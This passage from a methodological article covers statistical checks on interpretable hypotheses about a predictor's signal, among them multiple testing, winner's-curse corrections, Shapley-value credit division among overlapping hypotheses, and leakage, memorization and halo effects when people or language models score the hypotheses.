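Without a correction, about ten true hypotheses and nine worthless ones pass. The true ones are more likely to pass if chance has exaggerated their effects, so their measured R-squared averages 0.004, twice its real value. The worthless ones appear to contribute almost 0.003 each. Together, the 19 seem to explain more than the full list they came from.

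The Bonferroni correction removes nearly all the worthless hypotheses, but it also removes 19 of the 20 true ones. Coverage falls to 10%, and even that is too high, because the measured R-squared of the one true hypothesis that passes is about four times its real value. With 20,000 cases, almost all the true hypotheses would pass, and coverage would be close to 50%.

Results on the Congress speeches suggest that many weak hypotheses can matter in practice. Movva and colleagues compared performance at each stage of their method, and the only loss on this data set came from using 20 features instead of all 4,096. When they generated 100 hypotheses instead of 20, the number of significant ones rose from 15 to 33.

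A researcher should therefore estimate coverage by measuring the whole list on new cases, including hypotheses that are not significant there. Worthless hypotheses do little harm if the new sample is large, because adjusted R-squared accounts for their weights. The corrected p-values can go next to the individual hypotheses to show which have enough evidence to stand as separate claims.

### Correcting the effect of a winner

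Researchers often also want to report how strong their best hypothesis is. The highest of several estimates tends to be too high, which economists call the winner's curse. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2018) develops corrections for this. One of its examples is a job-training programme for high-school dropouts at 13 sites. The programme raised earnings by over $6,500 in two years at the most successful site, in San Jose. When the US Department of Labor tried to copy that site's programme at 12 others, the estimated effect was −$1,135. In simulations based on the original 13 estimates, the usual estimate for the best site was too high about 85% of the time, and its 95% confidence interval contained the true effect only about 80% of the time.

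One of the corrections takes into account that the winner had to beat the runner-up. Suppose the best hypothesis has a measured correlation of 0.12 with the outcome, the standard error is 0.04, and the estimates are independent and roughly normal. The corrected value is the true correlation for which 0.12 would be the median of all the estimates that beat the runner-up. It depends on the size of the lead:

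| Runner-up's correlation | Winner's corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 0.115 | −0.10 |

A clear winner needs almost no correction. The San Jose site won clearly, so Andrews and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse alone cannot explain the failed replication. When the top candidates are nearly tied, this conditional correction can give absurd values and very wide intervals. They therefore recommend a hybrid, which first calculates a range likely to contain the true values of all the candidates and then uses it to limit the correction.

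They also estimated how much more children from low-income families would earn as adults if they grew up in the most promising neighbourhoods of 50 US urban areas. Before correction, the average gain was 12.25 percentile points of income, with intervals averaging 1.13 points wide. The hybrid correction lowered the average gain to 10.27 points and widened the intervals to 3.58 on average, while the conditional correction gave 8.19 points and an average width of 21.46. More recent work has looked for narrower intervals. *Valuing Winners* (2026) found the hybrid intervals too cautious in simulations, and *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) proposes a method that also covers the top few candidates.

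These corrections apply to one selected estimate, so they can't fix the coverage of a list after a significance test has removed its weak hypotheses. They could help a researcher who calculates coverage for several complete lists and reports the highest. Carlson recommends them for a similar problem, in which a researcher tests several descriptions of one concept and reports the accuracy of the best one.

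No correction is necessary if the researcher picks the winner on one sample and measures its effect on another, but the choice is less reliable. In the job-training simulations, using only half the data to choose the site lowered the chosen site's average true effect by more than 25%.

A fresh sample removes only the exaggeration caused by luck. For the 13 hypotheses that Zhong and colleagues presented, the average difference between the two collections was 0.29 when a language model scored the first half of the texts, and 0.12 when people scored texts from the second half. The original p-values were as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so luck can explain little of the first-half difference, and most of the drop probably comes from the change of scorer.

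## How should credit be divided among overlapping hypotheses?

Testing a list of hypotheses on new cases gives a single figure for the share of the predictor's signal that the whole list explains. Readers will also want to know how much each hypothesis contributes, but often there is no single correct answer because hypotheses overlap. Suppose "well-groomed" and "tidy appearance" each explain 10% of the variance of a predictor's output. If raters give every defendant the same score on both, the two together still explain only 10%, so adding the separate figures counts the same signal twice.

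### Shares alone, last and joint

A hypothesis's share alone is its coverage in a regression with no other hypotheses. Its share when added last is the coverage lost if the researcher removes it from the full list and refits the regression. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, call this loss LOCO, for "leave out covariates". The joint share is the coverage of the full list.

With two hypotheses, all of these depend on three correlations. Let r₁ and r₂ be the hypotheses' correlations with the target, and let c be the correlation between their scores. Then

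joint R-squared = (r₁² + r₂² − 2 × r₁ × r₂ × c) / (1 − c²)

If each hypothesis explains 10% alone and both correlate positively with the target, this simplifies to 20% / (1 + c).

| Correlation between the hypotheses | Sum of shares alone | Joint share | Share of each when added last |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 13.3% | 3.3% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 10.5% | 0.5% |
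| 1 | 20% | 10% | 0% |

In the bottom row, removing either hypothesis alone leaves the explained signal unchanged, but removing both eliminates it. Verdinelli and Wasserman warn that users could misread a zero change like this as a sign that a variable is irrelevant.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer the correlation between two predictors from their separate and combined R-squared. Ludwig and Mullainathan asked 15 people who work in a public defender's office or a legal aid society to look at pairs of mug shots and guess which defendant the judge had detained. Across 360 observations, the guesses have an R-squared of 0.0165 on judges' decisions and the network's predictions have 0.0166. Together they reach 0.0338, close to the sum of 0.0331. Two equally strong predictors add up like this only if they are uncorrelated, so the practitioners' guesses seem to draw on different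 information from the network's predictions. But the sample is small enough that a moderate overlap could have gone undetected.

### When the joint share exceeds the sum

In the top row of the table, the hypotheses together explain twice the sum of their separate shares. Statisticians call this suppression, and a mild case occurs in the mug-shot study. Grooming alone has an R-squared of 0.0247 on the network's output m(x), and gender alone has 0.1954. These add up to 0.2201, but a regression with both has an R-squared of 0.2249.

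The network predicts more detention for men and less for well-groomed people. The coefficients imply that a defendant who scored one point higher for grooming was about 1.3 percentage points more likely to be male. Because men looked slightly better groomed on average, each relationship looks weaker when the other variable is left out. Adding gender to the regression changes the coefficient on grooming from −0.0172 to −0.0188.

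A hypothesis can be useful even if it predicts nothing by itself, so a researcher who tests each hypothesis separately may discard useful ones. Suppose raters tend to give higher grooming scores to people in bright photographs, and brightness is uncorrelated with the network's output. If grooming scores alone explain 10% of the variance in the output and have a correlation of 0.6 with brightness, adding brightness raises R-squared to 10% / (1 − 0.36), or 15.6%, because the regression can subtract the effect of lighting from the grooming scores.

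### What grooming adds to the known features

Ludwig and Mullainathan regressed m(x) on growing sets of known variables, with and without grooming. Comparing the two regressions for each set shows how much grooming adds.

| Variables already in the regression | R-squared without grooming | R-squared with grooming | Added by grooming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.0247 | 0.0247 |
| Gender | 0.1954 | 0.2249 | 0.0295 |
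| Gender, age and race | 0.1992 | 0.2262 | 0.0270 |
| The above and skin tone | 0.2038 | 0.2310 | 0.0272 |
| The above and four rated facial traits | 0.2195 | 0.2337 | 0.0142 |
| The above and participants' guesses | 0.2228 | 0.2361 | 0.0133 |

The contribution halves when the regression includes the facial traits. The coefficient on one of these traits, attractiveness, is −0.0055 without grooming in the regression and 0.0006 with it, so attractiveness had apparently been acting as a proxy for grooming.

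All the variables together explain 0.2361 of the variation. Grooming accounts for about 10% of that total alone and 6% when added last. (Ludwig and Mullainathan give the first figure as 11%.) Heavy-facedness hardly overlaps with the other variables. It explains 0.0384 alone and 0.0366 when added after all of them, including grooming.

The difference is larger for judges' actual decisions. Grooming alone has an R-squared of 0.0021, or 6% of the network's 0.0331. When added last, it contributes 0.0003, or 1%, and its coefficient is about twice its standard error. Heavy-facedness's share falls much less, from 13% alone to 11% when added last. Someone arguing for or against the importance of grooming to judges could therefore quote whichever figure suited their case.

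### Averaging over all orders

A common compromise is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members. A hypothesis's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the explained signal, taken over all the orders in which a researcher could add the hypotheses.

If the last row of the table has only two "players", grooming and the block of known variables, there are two possible orders. Grooming adds 0.0247 if it comes first and 0.0133 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is

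(0.0247 + 0.0133) / 2 = 0.0190

which is 8% of 0.2361. The known variables add 0.2228 or 0.2114 and receive 0.2171, the other 92%.

For k hypotheses, let v(S) be the coverage of a subset S. The credit of hypothesis j is

credit of j = sum over all S without j of [|S|! × (k − |S| − 1)! / k!] × [v(S and j) − v(S)]

where |S| is the number of hypotheses in S. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before j.

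Shapley proved that this is the only division with the following four properties. The credits add up to the total. Two hypotheses that always add the same amount get the same credit. A hypothesis that never adds anything gets none. If v is the sum of two other measures, each hypothesis's credit under v is the sum of its credits under those two measures.

Adding heavy-facedness as a third player requires the R-squareds of seven combinations. Ludwig and Mullainathan's tables contain six. The missing one is the known variables with heavy-facedness but without grooming, and their coefficients make it possible to estimate it. What a variable adds last to a regression is proportional to its squared coefficient, multiplied by the part of its variance that the other variables do not explain. Next to the known variables, grooming has a coefficient of −0.0153 and adds 0.0133. With heavy-facedness also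 in the regression, the coefficient shrinks to −0.0133. Since grooming and heavy-facedness are nearly uncorrelated, grooming should then add about

0.0133 × (0.0133 / 0.0153)² ≈ 0.0100

All seven variables and blocks of variables together reach 0.2727, so the missing R-squared is about 0.2627. The six orders then give these contributions:

| Order | Known variables | Grooming | Heavy-facedness |
|---|---|---|---|
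| Known, grooming, heavy | 0.2228 | 0.0133 | 0.0366 |
| Known, heavy, grooming | 0.2228 | 0.0100 | 0.0399 |
| Grooming, known, heavy | 0.2114 | 0.0247 | 0.0366 |
| Grooming, heavy, known | 0.2124 | 0.0247 | 0.0356 |
| Heavy, known, grooming | 0.2243 | 0.0100 | 0.0384 |
| Heavy, grooming, known | 0.2124 | 0.0219 | 0.0384 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.2177 | 0.0174 | 0.0376 |

The averages add up to 0.2727, which is the share of the variance of the network's output that the named variables explain together. Grooming gets 6% of this total, heavy-facedness 14% and the known variables 80%. As percentages of the output's whole variance, these shares are 1.7%, 3.8% and 21.8%, and 73% remains unexplained. A reader can easily confuse the two kinds of percentage, so an article that gives grooming "6% of the credit" should also state the total.

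A claim of discovery requires the known variables to be in the baseline, so only the first two orders count. Grooming's credit then falls to about 0.012, while heavy-facedness stays at about 0.038.

### From R-squared to any predictor

Lindeman, Merenda and Gold described this way of dividing R-squared in a 1980 statistics textbook. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) mentions later versions for linear regression by Kruskal in 1987 and by Lipovetsky and Conklin in 2001.

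Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, extended the idea to any trained model and any loss, such as squared error or log-loss. Their method, SAGE, hides variables from the existing model instead of retraining it for each subset. It averages the model's predictions over possible values of the hidden variables and measures how much worse the predictions become. Ideally, the substituted values should fit the visible variables, but in practice SAGE draws them from other cases without checking this, which can produce impossible combinations.

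Covert and colleagues tested whether the credits predict how well subsets of variables perform. For five data sets, they generated several thousand subsets each, retrained a model on every subset, and correlated its performance with the sum of the credits of its variables:

| Data set | Shares alone | Shares when added last | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Bicycle rentals | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
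| Credit quality | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.96 |
| Breast cancer genes | 0.87 | −0.04 | 0.86 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.49 | −0.45 | 0.49 |

The share a variable explains when added last is useless for the genes and the digits, probably because many variables carry nearly the same information, so removing any one makes little difference. SAGE does much better, but hardly better than the share each variable explains alone. Its main advantage over those shares is that its credits add up to the right total, which a correlation does not measure.

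For readable hypotheses, refitting the regression is usually better. Suppose two paraphrases have identical scores and the regression gives one of them all the weight. If the researcher keeps these weights and fills in hidden scores at random, the other paraphrase gets no credit. Refitting splits the credit equally between them. The researcher also can't hide hypothesis scores from the predictor itself, because its inputs are pixels or words, not scores for grooming.

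Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, do refit. They define v(S) as the best accuracy any model could reach with the variables in S, on whichever scale the researcher chooses. They estimate it by training a model on one part of the data and testing it on another, or by cross-validation. They then fit credits to the measured accuracies as closely as possible, while requiring the credits to add up to the total.

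### Sampling orders

A list of k hypotheses has 2ᵏ subsets, each with its own regression. With 20 hypotheses, that makes 1,048,576 regressions, which a computer can still run because each needs only the correlations among the scores and the target. With 100 hypotheses, there are more than 10³⁰, too many to run. The researcher can instead shuffle the list, add the hypotheses to the regression one at a time, record how much each improves the fit, and average each hypothesis's improvement over many shuffles.

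The error from sampling only some of the orders shrinks with the square root of the number sampled. In the six orders above, grooming's contribution has a standard deviation of about 0.0065. With 1,000 random orders, its estimated credit would have a standard error of 0.0065 / √1,000, or about 0.0002. Covert and colleagues suggest stopping when the largest standard error is below some small fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest credit. Sampling more orders doesn't reduce the error that comes from having a limited number of cases.

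Williamson and Feng give confidence intervals that account for both kinds of error, and show that the number of sampled subsets needs to grow only in proportion to the number of cases. They draw very small and very large subsets most often, so the same ones come up repeatedly and far fewer models need to be trained. In one application, they predicted deaths in intensive care from 37 variables in 4,000 patient records. Of the 137 billion possible subsets, they trained models on only 119, which took two hours.

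They did this once with decision trees and once with neural networks, and the two rankings agreed fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.71. When they instead ranked variables by their average influence on each model's individual predictions, the correlation was only 0.37. The confidence intervals for the credits were wide even with 4,000 patients, so small differences in credit probably mean little.

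Training many models takes a lot of computation, though this matters less for a regression on 20 hypotheses than for a neural network. Recent work differs on whether the computation is worthwhile. *xplainfi* (2026), an R package, includes SAGE and approximates it by sampling. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) uses Shapley values only as a benchmark and focuses on measures that are easier to compute and whose uncertainty is easier to estimate.

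On held-out data, a credit can be negative, because adding a worthless hypothesis may make predictions slightly worse. Williamson and Feng report negative estimates that were close to zero, with confidence intervals that included zero. Publishing such values is better than rounding them up to zero, because the rounded credits would no longer add up to the total.

### Credit for irrelevant hypotheses

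A hypothesis can get credit just because it correlates with one that matters. Williamson and Feng simulated an outcome that depends directly on only three of 200 variables. Another variable has no direct effect but has a correlation of 0.7 with one of the three. Its Shapley value, measured by R-squared, is 0.04, compared with 0.19 for the variable it correlates with.

Because these two variables are independent of the other 198, each one's Shapley value is the average of the share it explains alone and the share it explains when added last. Those shares are 0.08 and 0 for the irrelevant variable, and 0.23 and 0.15 for the relevant one.

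Kumar and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether an irrelevant variable should get credit. A loan model may never see an applicant's race but use a postcode that reveals it, and an auditor would want race to get credit. But credit for an irrelevant variable misleads someone who wants to know what a judge reacts to.

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) considers such credit a defect and shows that some modified versions of SAGE avoid it under certain assumptions. One of them fills in hidden variables independently of the visible ones, so a variable that the model ignores can never change a prediction. But this brings back the impossible combinations, and Kumar and colleagues point out that the credits then depend on how a model behaves on inputs unlike any in its training data.

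Measuring a variable's share when it is added last also gives the irrelevant variable no credit, but only if the relevant one is on the list. If it is missing, the irrelevant variable explains 0.08 by every measure, so dividing credit differently cannot correct for a missing hypothesis.

### Paraphrases change the division

Kumar and colleagues show that adding an exact copy of one variable changes the credit of all the others, although the copy contains no new information. Suppose hypotheses A and B each explain 10% alone and 13.3% together, so each gets 6.7%. The researcher now adds a perfect paraphrase of B. The total stays at 13.3%, but A comes before both versions of B in only a third of the orders. Its credit becomes

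(1/3) × 10% + (2/3) × 3.3% = 5.6%

The two versions of B get 3.9% each, or 7.8% together. With n versions of B, A's credit is

10% / (n + 1) + 3.3% × n / (n + 1)

With nine versions, A's share falls to 4.0%, and it approaches its last-added share of 3.3% as n grows. A researcher could therefore make a favourite idea look more important by listing it in several wordings. The same inflation can happen by accident, as in the email experiment, where three machine-derived concepts picked up the same polite phrase.

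Splitting credit among paraphrases also makes each one look weak. If a hypothesis that explains 10% of the signal appears in 20 wordings, each wording gets 0.5%. Williamson and Feng argue that Shapley values address the problem of correlated variables, because identical variables get equal, positive credit instead of zero. Verdinelli and Wasserman reply that a reader who sees 20 tiny credits will still conclude that none of the variables matters. Both are right about the arithmetic, but the reply is more relevant to a list of hypotheses, because readers tend to look at the entries one by one.

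The simplest solution is to merge duplicates before dividing credit. The researcher can keep one wording or average the scores of all the wordings. Hypotheses that are related but distinct, such as "unshaven" and "messy hair", can stay separate in the regression and count as one player when credit is divided. Williamson and Feng suggest such grouping for measurements from the same medical device, and the known variables in the mug-shot example were grouped this way. The number of paraphrases in a group then doesn't affect the credit given to hypotheses outside it.

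The choice of groups affects the result. If gender and the facial traits had been separate players, grooming's credit would have depended on more of the combinations in the table of known variables, where grooming adds between 0.0133 and 0.0295. Researchers should therefore form groups before they see any credits, either by meaning or by a fixed rule such as a correlation above 0.8 between scores.

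For borderline cases, Verdinelli and Wasserman propose starting with one variable and adding others in order of their correlation with it, strongest first. At each step, the researcher calculates how much accuracy the model loses without the whole group. If "well-groomed" has a last-added share near zero but the share jumps when "tidy appearance" joins the group, the two overlap, so removing only one understates its contribution.

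### Choosing which hypotheses to keep

Using Shapley values to shorten a list can select the wrong hypotheses. Suppose two paraphrases of one hypothesis each explain 10% of the signal, and together still explain 10%, while an unrelated hypothesis explains 6%. The paraphrases get 5% each and the unrelated hypothesis gets 6%. If there is room for only one, ranking by Shapley value selects the hypothesis that explains 6% over one that explains 10%. Deleting every hypothesis that adds nothing when added last would be worse, because it would remove both paraphrases.

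*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, cites similar counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen. It concludes that Shapley's properties alone do not make the credits suitable for selecting variables. A researcher who wants the best five hypotheses should compare the joint coverage of different sets of five on the development data.

### Interactions and causes

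Requiring credits to add up to the total can also produce strange results when hypotheses explain something only in combination. In the example of two courts that treat unshaven defendants in opposite ways, neither the court nor "unshaven" explains anything alone, but together they explain 4%. The Shapley value gives 2% to each. Verdinelli and Wasserman question why importance should be additive in such cases. Here it would be more informative to report the 4% for the pair and explain that the relationship reverses between courts.

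Williamson and Feng caution that credit, like any correlation, doesn't show what causes the outcome. Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal to use only orders in which causes come before their effects. In the simulation with the correlated pair, the relevant variable would get all 0.23 if it caused the irrelevant one. If the irrelevant variable caused the relevant one, the split would be 0.08 and 0.15. The data and the predictor are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the researcher's causal assumption. Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity a significant limitation. But when researchers have good evidence about the causal order, using it is more defensible than averaging over orders they know to be wrong.

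### What to report

Verdinelli and Wasserman advise against Shapley values for general use. They object, among other things, that most of the subsets in the average give poor models that nobody would use, and that the result is hard to interpret. A last-added share is easier to interpret because it is the accuracy lost without that variable.

They prefer to divide the last-added share by the part of the variable's variance that the other variables do not explain. In a linear regression, this gives the squared coefficient, which measures how strongly the prediction responds to a hypothesis when the others stay fixed. Overlap does not shrink it. But these values do not add up to coverage, so they cannot show how much of the signal each hypothesis explains. The coefficients are also undefined for perfect paraphrases, because no data could show which of two identical scores matters.

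Publishing the shares alone and last next to the Shapley value avoids most of these problems. For the network's output, the result looks like this:

| | Alone | Added last | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known variables | 0.2228 | 0.2124 | 0.2177 |
| Heavy-facedness | 0.0384 | 0.0366 | 0.0376 |
| Grooming | 0.0247 | 0.0100 | 0.0174 |
| Sum | 0.2859 | 0.2590 | 0.2727 |

The joint R-squared is 0.2727, and only the Shapley values add up to it. Heavy-facedness has a narrow range, so its credit hardly depends on the method. For grooming, the share when used alone is two and a half times the share when added last, so any single number for it would depend largely on the convention used.

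### Dividing an inflated total

Shapley values divide whatever total the researcher supplies. The 20 noise hypotheses had a joint R-squared of 0.23 on the cases used to select them. Dividing this total would give them an average credit of more than 1% each, and the credits would satisfy all four of Shapley's properties. The researcher therefore has to estimate the total on held-out data before dividing it.

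A ceiling that is too low is harder to notice because it inflates every hypothesis's share by the same factor. The proportions between the hypotheses stay correct, so the error can't be detected from the division alone. Shapley values can't correct for an unsuitable scale either. They make AUC shares add up to the total, but they don't make AUC a better measure of explained variance.

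## What leaks in when people or language models score hypotheses on the predictor's own inputs?

Coverage can be too high even on held-out data, because the scores may contain more information than the hypotheses describe. In the mug-shot study, workers rated grooming while looking at the same kind of photograph that the network uses to predict detention. If a friendly expression leads workers to rate grooming slightly higher, and the network's prediction also depends on expression, the grooming ratings will correlate with m(x) partly because of expression, but the regression will attribute the whole correlation to the grooming hypothesis.

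### Ten irrelevant hypotheses that explain half the signal

Even slight leakage adds up. Suppose ten hypotheses name features that are unrelated to the predictor and to one another, but every score picks up a little of the prediction:

score = irrelevant feature + 0.3 × m(x)

Here the feature and m(x) are standardised, so each has a variance of 1. The score has a variance of 1.09, of which m(x) contributes 0.09, so one such score explains 0.09 / 1.09, or about 8%, of the predictor's variance.

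A regression on several of these scores averages out the irrelevant features but not the leak. With k scores and a leak of size a,

coverage = k × a² / (1 + k × a²)

For ten scores this is 0.9 / 1.9, or 47%.

| Number of scores | Leak of 0.1 | Leak of 0.2 | Leak of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4% | 8% |
| 5 | 5% | 17% | 31% |
| 10 | 9% | 29% | 47% |
| 20 | 17% | 44% | 64% |
| 50 | 33% | 67% | 82% |

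Held-out data can't reveal the leak, because it is just as strong in new cases. With 500 cases, each of the ten scores would easily pass a Bonferroni test. They also look like separate ideas, since any two have a correlation of only 0.08 and each has a Shapley value of 4.7%. Measuring coverage on y doesn't help either, because the leaked part of the scores predicts y as well as the predictor does, so the share is again 47%. Leakage does less damage if the irrelevant features are correlated. When their correlation is 0.2, the ten scores explain 24%.

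### Accurate scores can still leak

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, give a formula that separates leakage from ordinary mistakes. Let v be the score that a perfectly careful reader would give, and s the actual score. Write the outcome as y = α × v + e, where e is the part that the hypothesis does not explain. Then

slope of y on s = α × (slope of v on s) + (slope of e on s)

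Random mistakes shrink the first term, an effect covered in the next section. The second term is leakage, which is zero only if the score carries no information about the unexplained part of the outcome.

A scorer's accuracy is a poor guide to this second term. Suppose judges detain 200 of 1,000 defendants, and half of the detained and half of the released have some irrelevant feature. A scorer labels 950 defendants correctly, but its 50 mistakes are all detained defendants whom it wrongly marks as having the feature. It therefore reports the feature for 75% of detained defendants and 50% of released ones. Although the scorer is 95% accurate, the worthless hypothesis gets an R-squared of 0.040 on judges' decisions, higher than the mug-shot network's 0.0331.

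### When the scorer knows the outcome

The scorer's mistakes would line up with the outcome this closely only if the scorer knew the outcome. Sometimes the input reveals it. A child-protection investigator who has decided to open a case may mention the decision in the note, and a scorer who reads this may look harder for signs of harm. The researcher should cut such sentences before anyone scores the notes and before training the predictor.

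A language model may have learned outcomes that appear nowhere in the input. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, gave Llama 2 excerpts from 1,000 earnings calls, in which managers present a company's results to investors. They used calls from September to November 2019 and asked the model to predict each company's risks for 2020. COVID-19 appears in 6.8% of its answers, although the name did not exist when the calls took place and the prompt told the model to use only information available then. Without that instruction, the figure was 12.2%. The model also picked the winners of very close elections to the US House of Representatives with 70% to 80% accuracy when given the candidates' biographies.

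A language model with knowledge of later events could give a company's 2019 earnings calls a higher score for "depends on fragile supply chains" if the company ran into trouble in 2020. The hypothesis would then seem to predict share prices better than it could from the calls alone.

A language model can recall a text without recalling the outcome that followed. Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of 10,000 descriptions of bills in the US Congress. It completed 344 of them word for word, and still completed 330 when told to ignore information from after the bill was introduced. Its predictions of whether a bill had passed the House were 91.2% accurate, but only 7.4% of the bills had passed, so predicting failure every time would have been 92.6% accurate. The risk of recalled outcomes is probably greater for the congressional speeches that Movva and colleagues used to test HypotheSAEs,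 because the outcome there is the speaker's party, which a model that recognises the speech is likely to recall.

Studies of stock-market forecasts show roughly how large the effect is. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares models trained only on text from before the forecast period with later versions of the same models. For one model, the return from trading on its signals rises from 28.3 to 33.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent) with the later version. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes a regression to test whether a model's forecasts work better for events it recalls more readily. According to ABFER's *Discussion*, conference slides on this test from the Asian Bureau of Finance and Economic Research, when recall is one standard deviation stronger, the forecasts' link to returns is stronger by about 32% of its baseline size, but recall makes no significant difference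 for events after the end of the training data. The same regression would work with hypothesis scores in place of forecasts.

Ludwig and colleagues recommend using documents that appeared after the model's training ended, or confidential ones such as unpublished case notes. They also show that a random sample from a known collection gives a valid estimate of how well a model predicts in that collection. Random sampling isn't enough for estimating coverage, because if the model has memorized outcomes throughout the collection, the sample will reproduce the inflated share.

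### Gaps that a model fills from memory

Recent models differ in how much memorized knowledge affects their scores. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) wrote short texts about people who shared a name with one of 995 public figures and asked three models to label each person's occupation, age and country from the text alone. When the text contradicted what the models had memorized about the famous person, all three followed the text. When the text gave no information, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly answered that they couldn't tell. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the famous person's occupation in 17.0% of cases, but never gave that occupation when the name was invented.

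Almost all of these unsupported labels (98.6%) were true of the famous person, so checking them against an encyclopedia would have made the model look highly accurate. The 17.0% rose to 25.7% when the prompt pressed for accuracy by warning that experts would check the labels and that inaccurate annotators would be dropped from the project.

Replacing the names with a placeholder brought the rate to zero, as did a one-sentence reminder that the person only shared a name with someone famous. But these texts contained little else that could identify anyone. Hiding names is a much weaker safeguard for long documents. In Sarkar and Vafa's longer earnings calls, GPT-4 identified 70% of the companies after the researchers removed the company names, and 61% after they also removed the products.

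### Impressions that colour a rating

A halo effect occurs when a general impression, or one striking quality, influences ratings of other qualities. This matters for mug shots because a predictor can pick up the same impression from the pixels. *Beauty and the Bias* (2025) tested for this effect in models that accept images by editing photographs to make faces more attractive and asking the models to choose between opposite traits, such as trustworthy and untrustworthy. The edits changed the answers significantly in 92.6% of the comparisons on average, nearly always towards the better trait.

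Text can have the same effect. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a language model labelled business models after reading that Peter Thiel, Elon Musk or an unknown person backed them. The famous names moved its labels by 12 to 13 percentage points.

It is unclear whether people or language models are more prone to this. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured how strongly the sub-scores that a rater gives one essay move together beyond what the quality of the essay explains. An initial comparison, which used different essays for models and people, suggested that the models had as much halo as trained human raters or more. When eleven models and two people scored the same essays on the same traits, the direction reversed:

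| Set of essays | Models, median | Models, range | Two trained people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Sunkavalli considers the question open, because these values change a lot with the essays and with the statistical model. The benefit of scoring each quality in a separate request is clearer. When six of the models did this instead of scoring all the qualities at once, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Someone scoring 20 hypotheses should therefore probably use 20 requests per case, or give each hypothesis to different people.

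A researcher can also measure the general impression directly and add it to the baseline. In the mug-shot study, including the four rated facial traits, such as attractiveness, in the baseline halves grooming's contribution to explaining the network's output. The half that disappears could be halo from these impressions or real overlap, since good grooming makes people more attractive, but the half that remains must have a different explanation.

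### Hypotheses vague enough to repeat the prediction

Anyone can read and score the hypothesis "looks like someone a judge would detain." It would explain as much of the predictor's signal as the scorer can detect, but nobody would learn anything about judges from it. Hypotheses this empty are easy to reject, but "looks rough" and "the note sounds worrying" are only somewhat better. The restaurant hypothesis about disappointment with the overall dining experience, which reached 86% of the R-squared of its full list, has much the same problem.

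Scorers can leak only the signal they can see in the input. In the mug-shot study, participants guessed which defendants the judge would detain. Adding these guesses to the known features raised the R-squared on the network's output by only 0.0033. Untrained people who rated faces on "likely to be detained" instead of "well-groomed" could therefore have leaked little new signal. This doesn't hold for people who have practised on the altered faces, which is another reason to use fresh raters. It also doesn't hold for a strong image model, which might see nearly everything the network sees.

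Researchers can estimate how much of a vague hypothesis's coverage comes from the scorer's own prediction by replacing the hypothesis with more concrete ones. For example, they could replace "looks rough" with "unshaven", "uncombed hair" and "torn clothing". If coverage falls from 30% to 12%, no concrete hypothesis yet accounts for the other 18 percentage points.

Ludwig and colleagues suggest that researchers ask whether any procedure, however expensive, would produce labels they trust. If not, researchers can still define the concept as whatever a certain model outputs for a certain prompt, but then coverage describes that model and prompt. When Ludwig and colleagues had five models label financial headlines as good or bad news for a company, using nine prompts, the estimated relationship between the labels and share prices varied in size and even in direction depending on the model and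 prompt.

### One model in several roles

The same language model often proposes the hypotheses and scores them. It may then give a phrase such as "formal tone" its own meaning, responding to the pattern that led it to suggest the phrase, whereas other readers would score the texts differently. If the predictor also uses that model's embeddings, the scores may reproduce the predictor's features under misleading names.

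The study of econometrics abstracts is a good test, because Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed the themes, scored the abstracts and made the direct classification that served as the ceiling. Its scores nevertheless gave a lower coverage than human scores:

| Who scored the held-out abstracts | Accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A human | 85% | 93% |
| Gemini | 81% | 67% |

Modarressi and colleagues think Gemini's scores are noisy versions of the human ones. Gemini also seems to apply one theme differently from the human. The human found more focus on microeconomic questions in the abstracts outside the team member's interests (0.89 against 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 3), while Gemini found less (0.38 against 0.55).

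The gap in accuracy comes from only four of the 100 abstracts, so it can't rule out leakage in other studies. The human scores may also contain some leakage. The scorer did not see the labels, but was on the same team as the person whose interests defined them, and may have had some idea of what that colleague likes to read.

A model may also favour its own ideas. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) asked models to rate research proposals labelled, sometimes wrongly, as written by the model itself or by someone else. The label changed overall scores by 0.196 points, while the true source changed them by an insignificant 0.011. Hiding who wrote a hypothesis should therefore prevent most of this favouritism. The model could still use words in its own way, and preventing that requires a different scorer. Another model from the same developer may be too similar.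 GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the generator and scorer in HypotheSAEs, probably learned from much of the same text.

### What each check can detect

| Check | What it catches or prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the outcome from scorers | Scores adjusted to fit the known outcome | Outcomes that the input reveals or a model remembers |
| Hiding the purpose of the study | Deliberate or unconscious attempts to predict the outcome | Halo effects |
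| A scorer unrelated to the generator | Words used in a private sense | Impressions that all scorers share |
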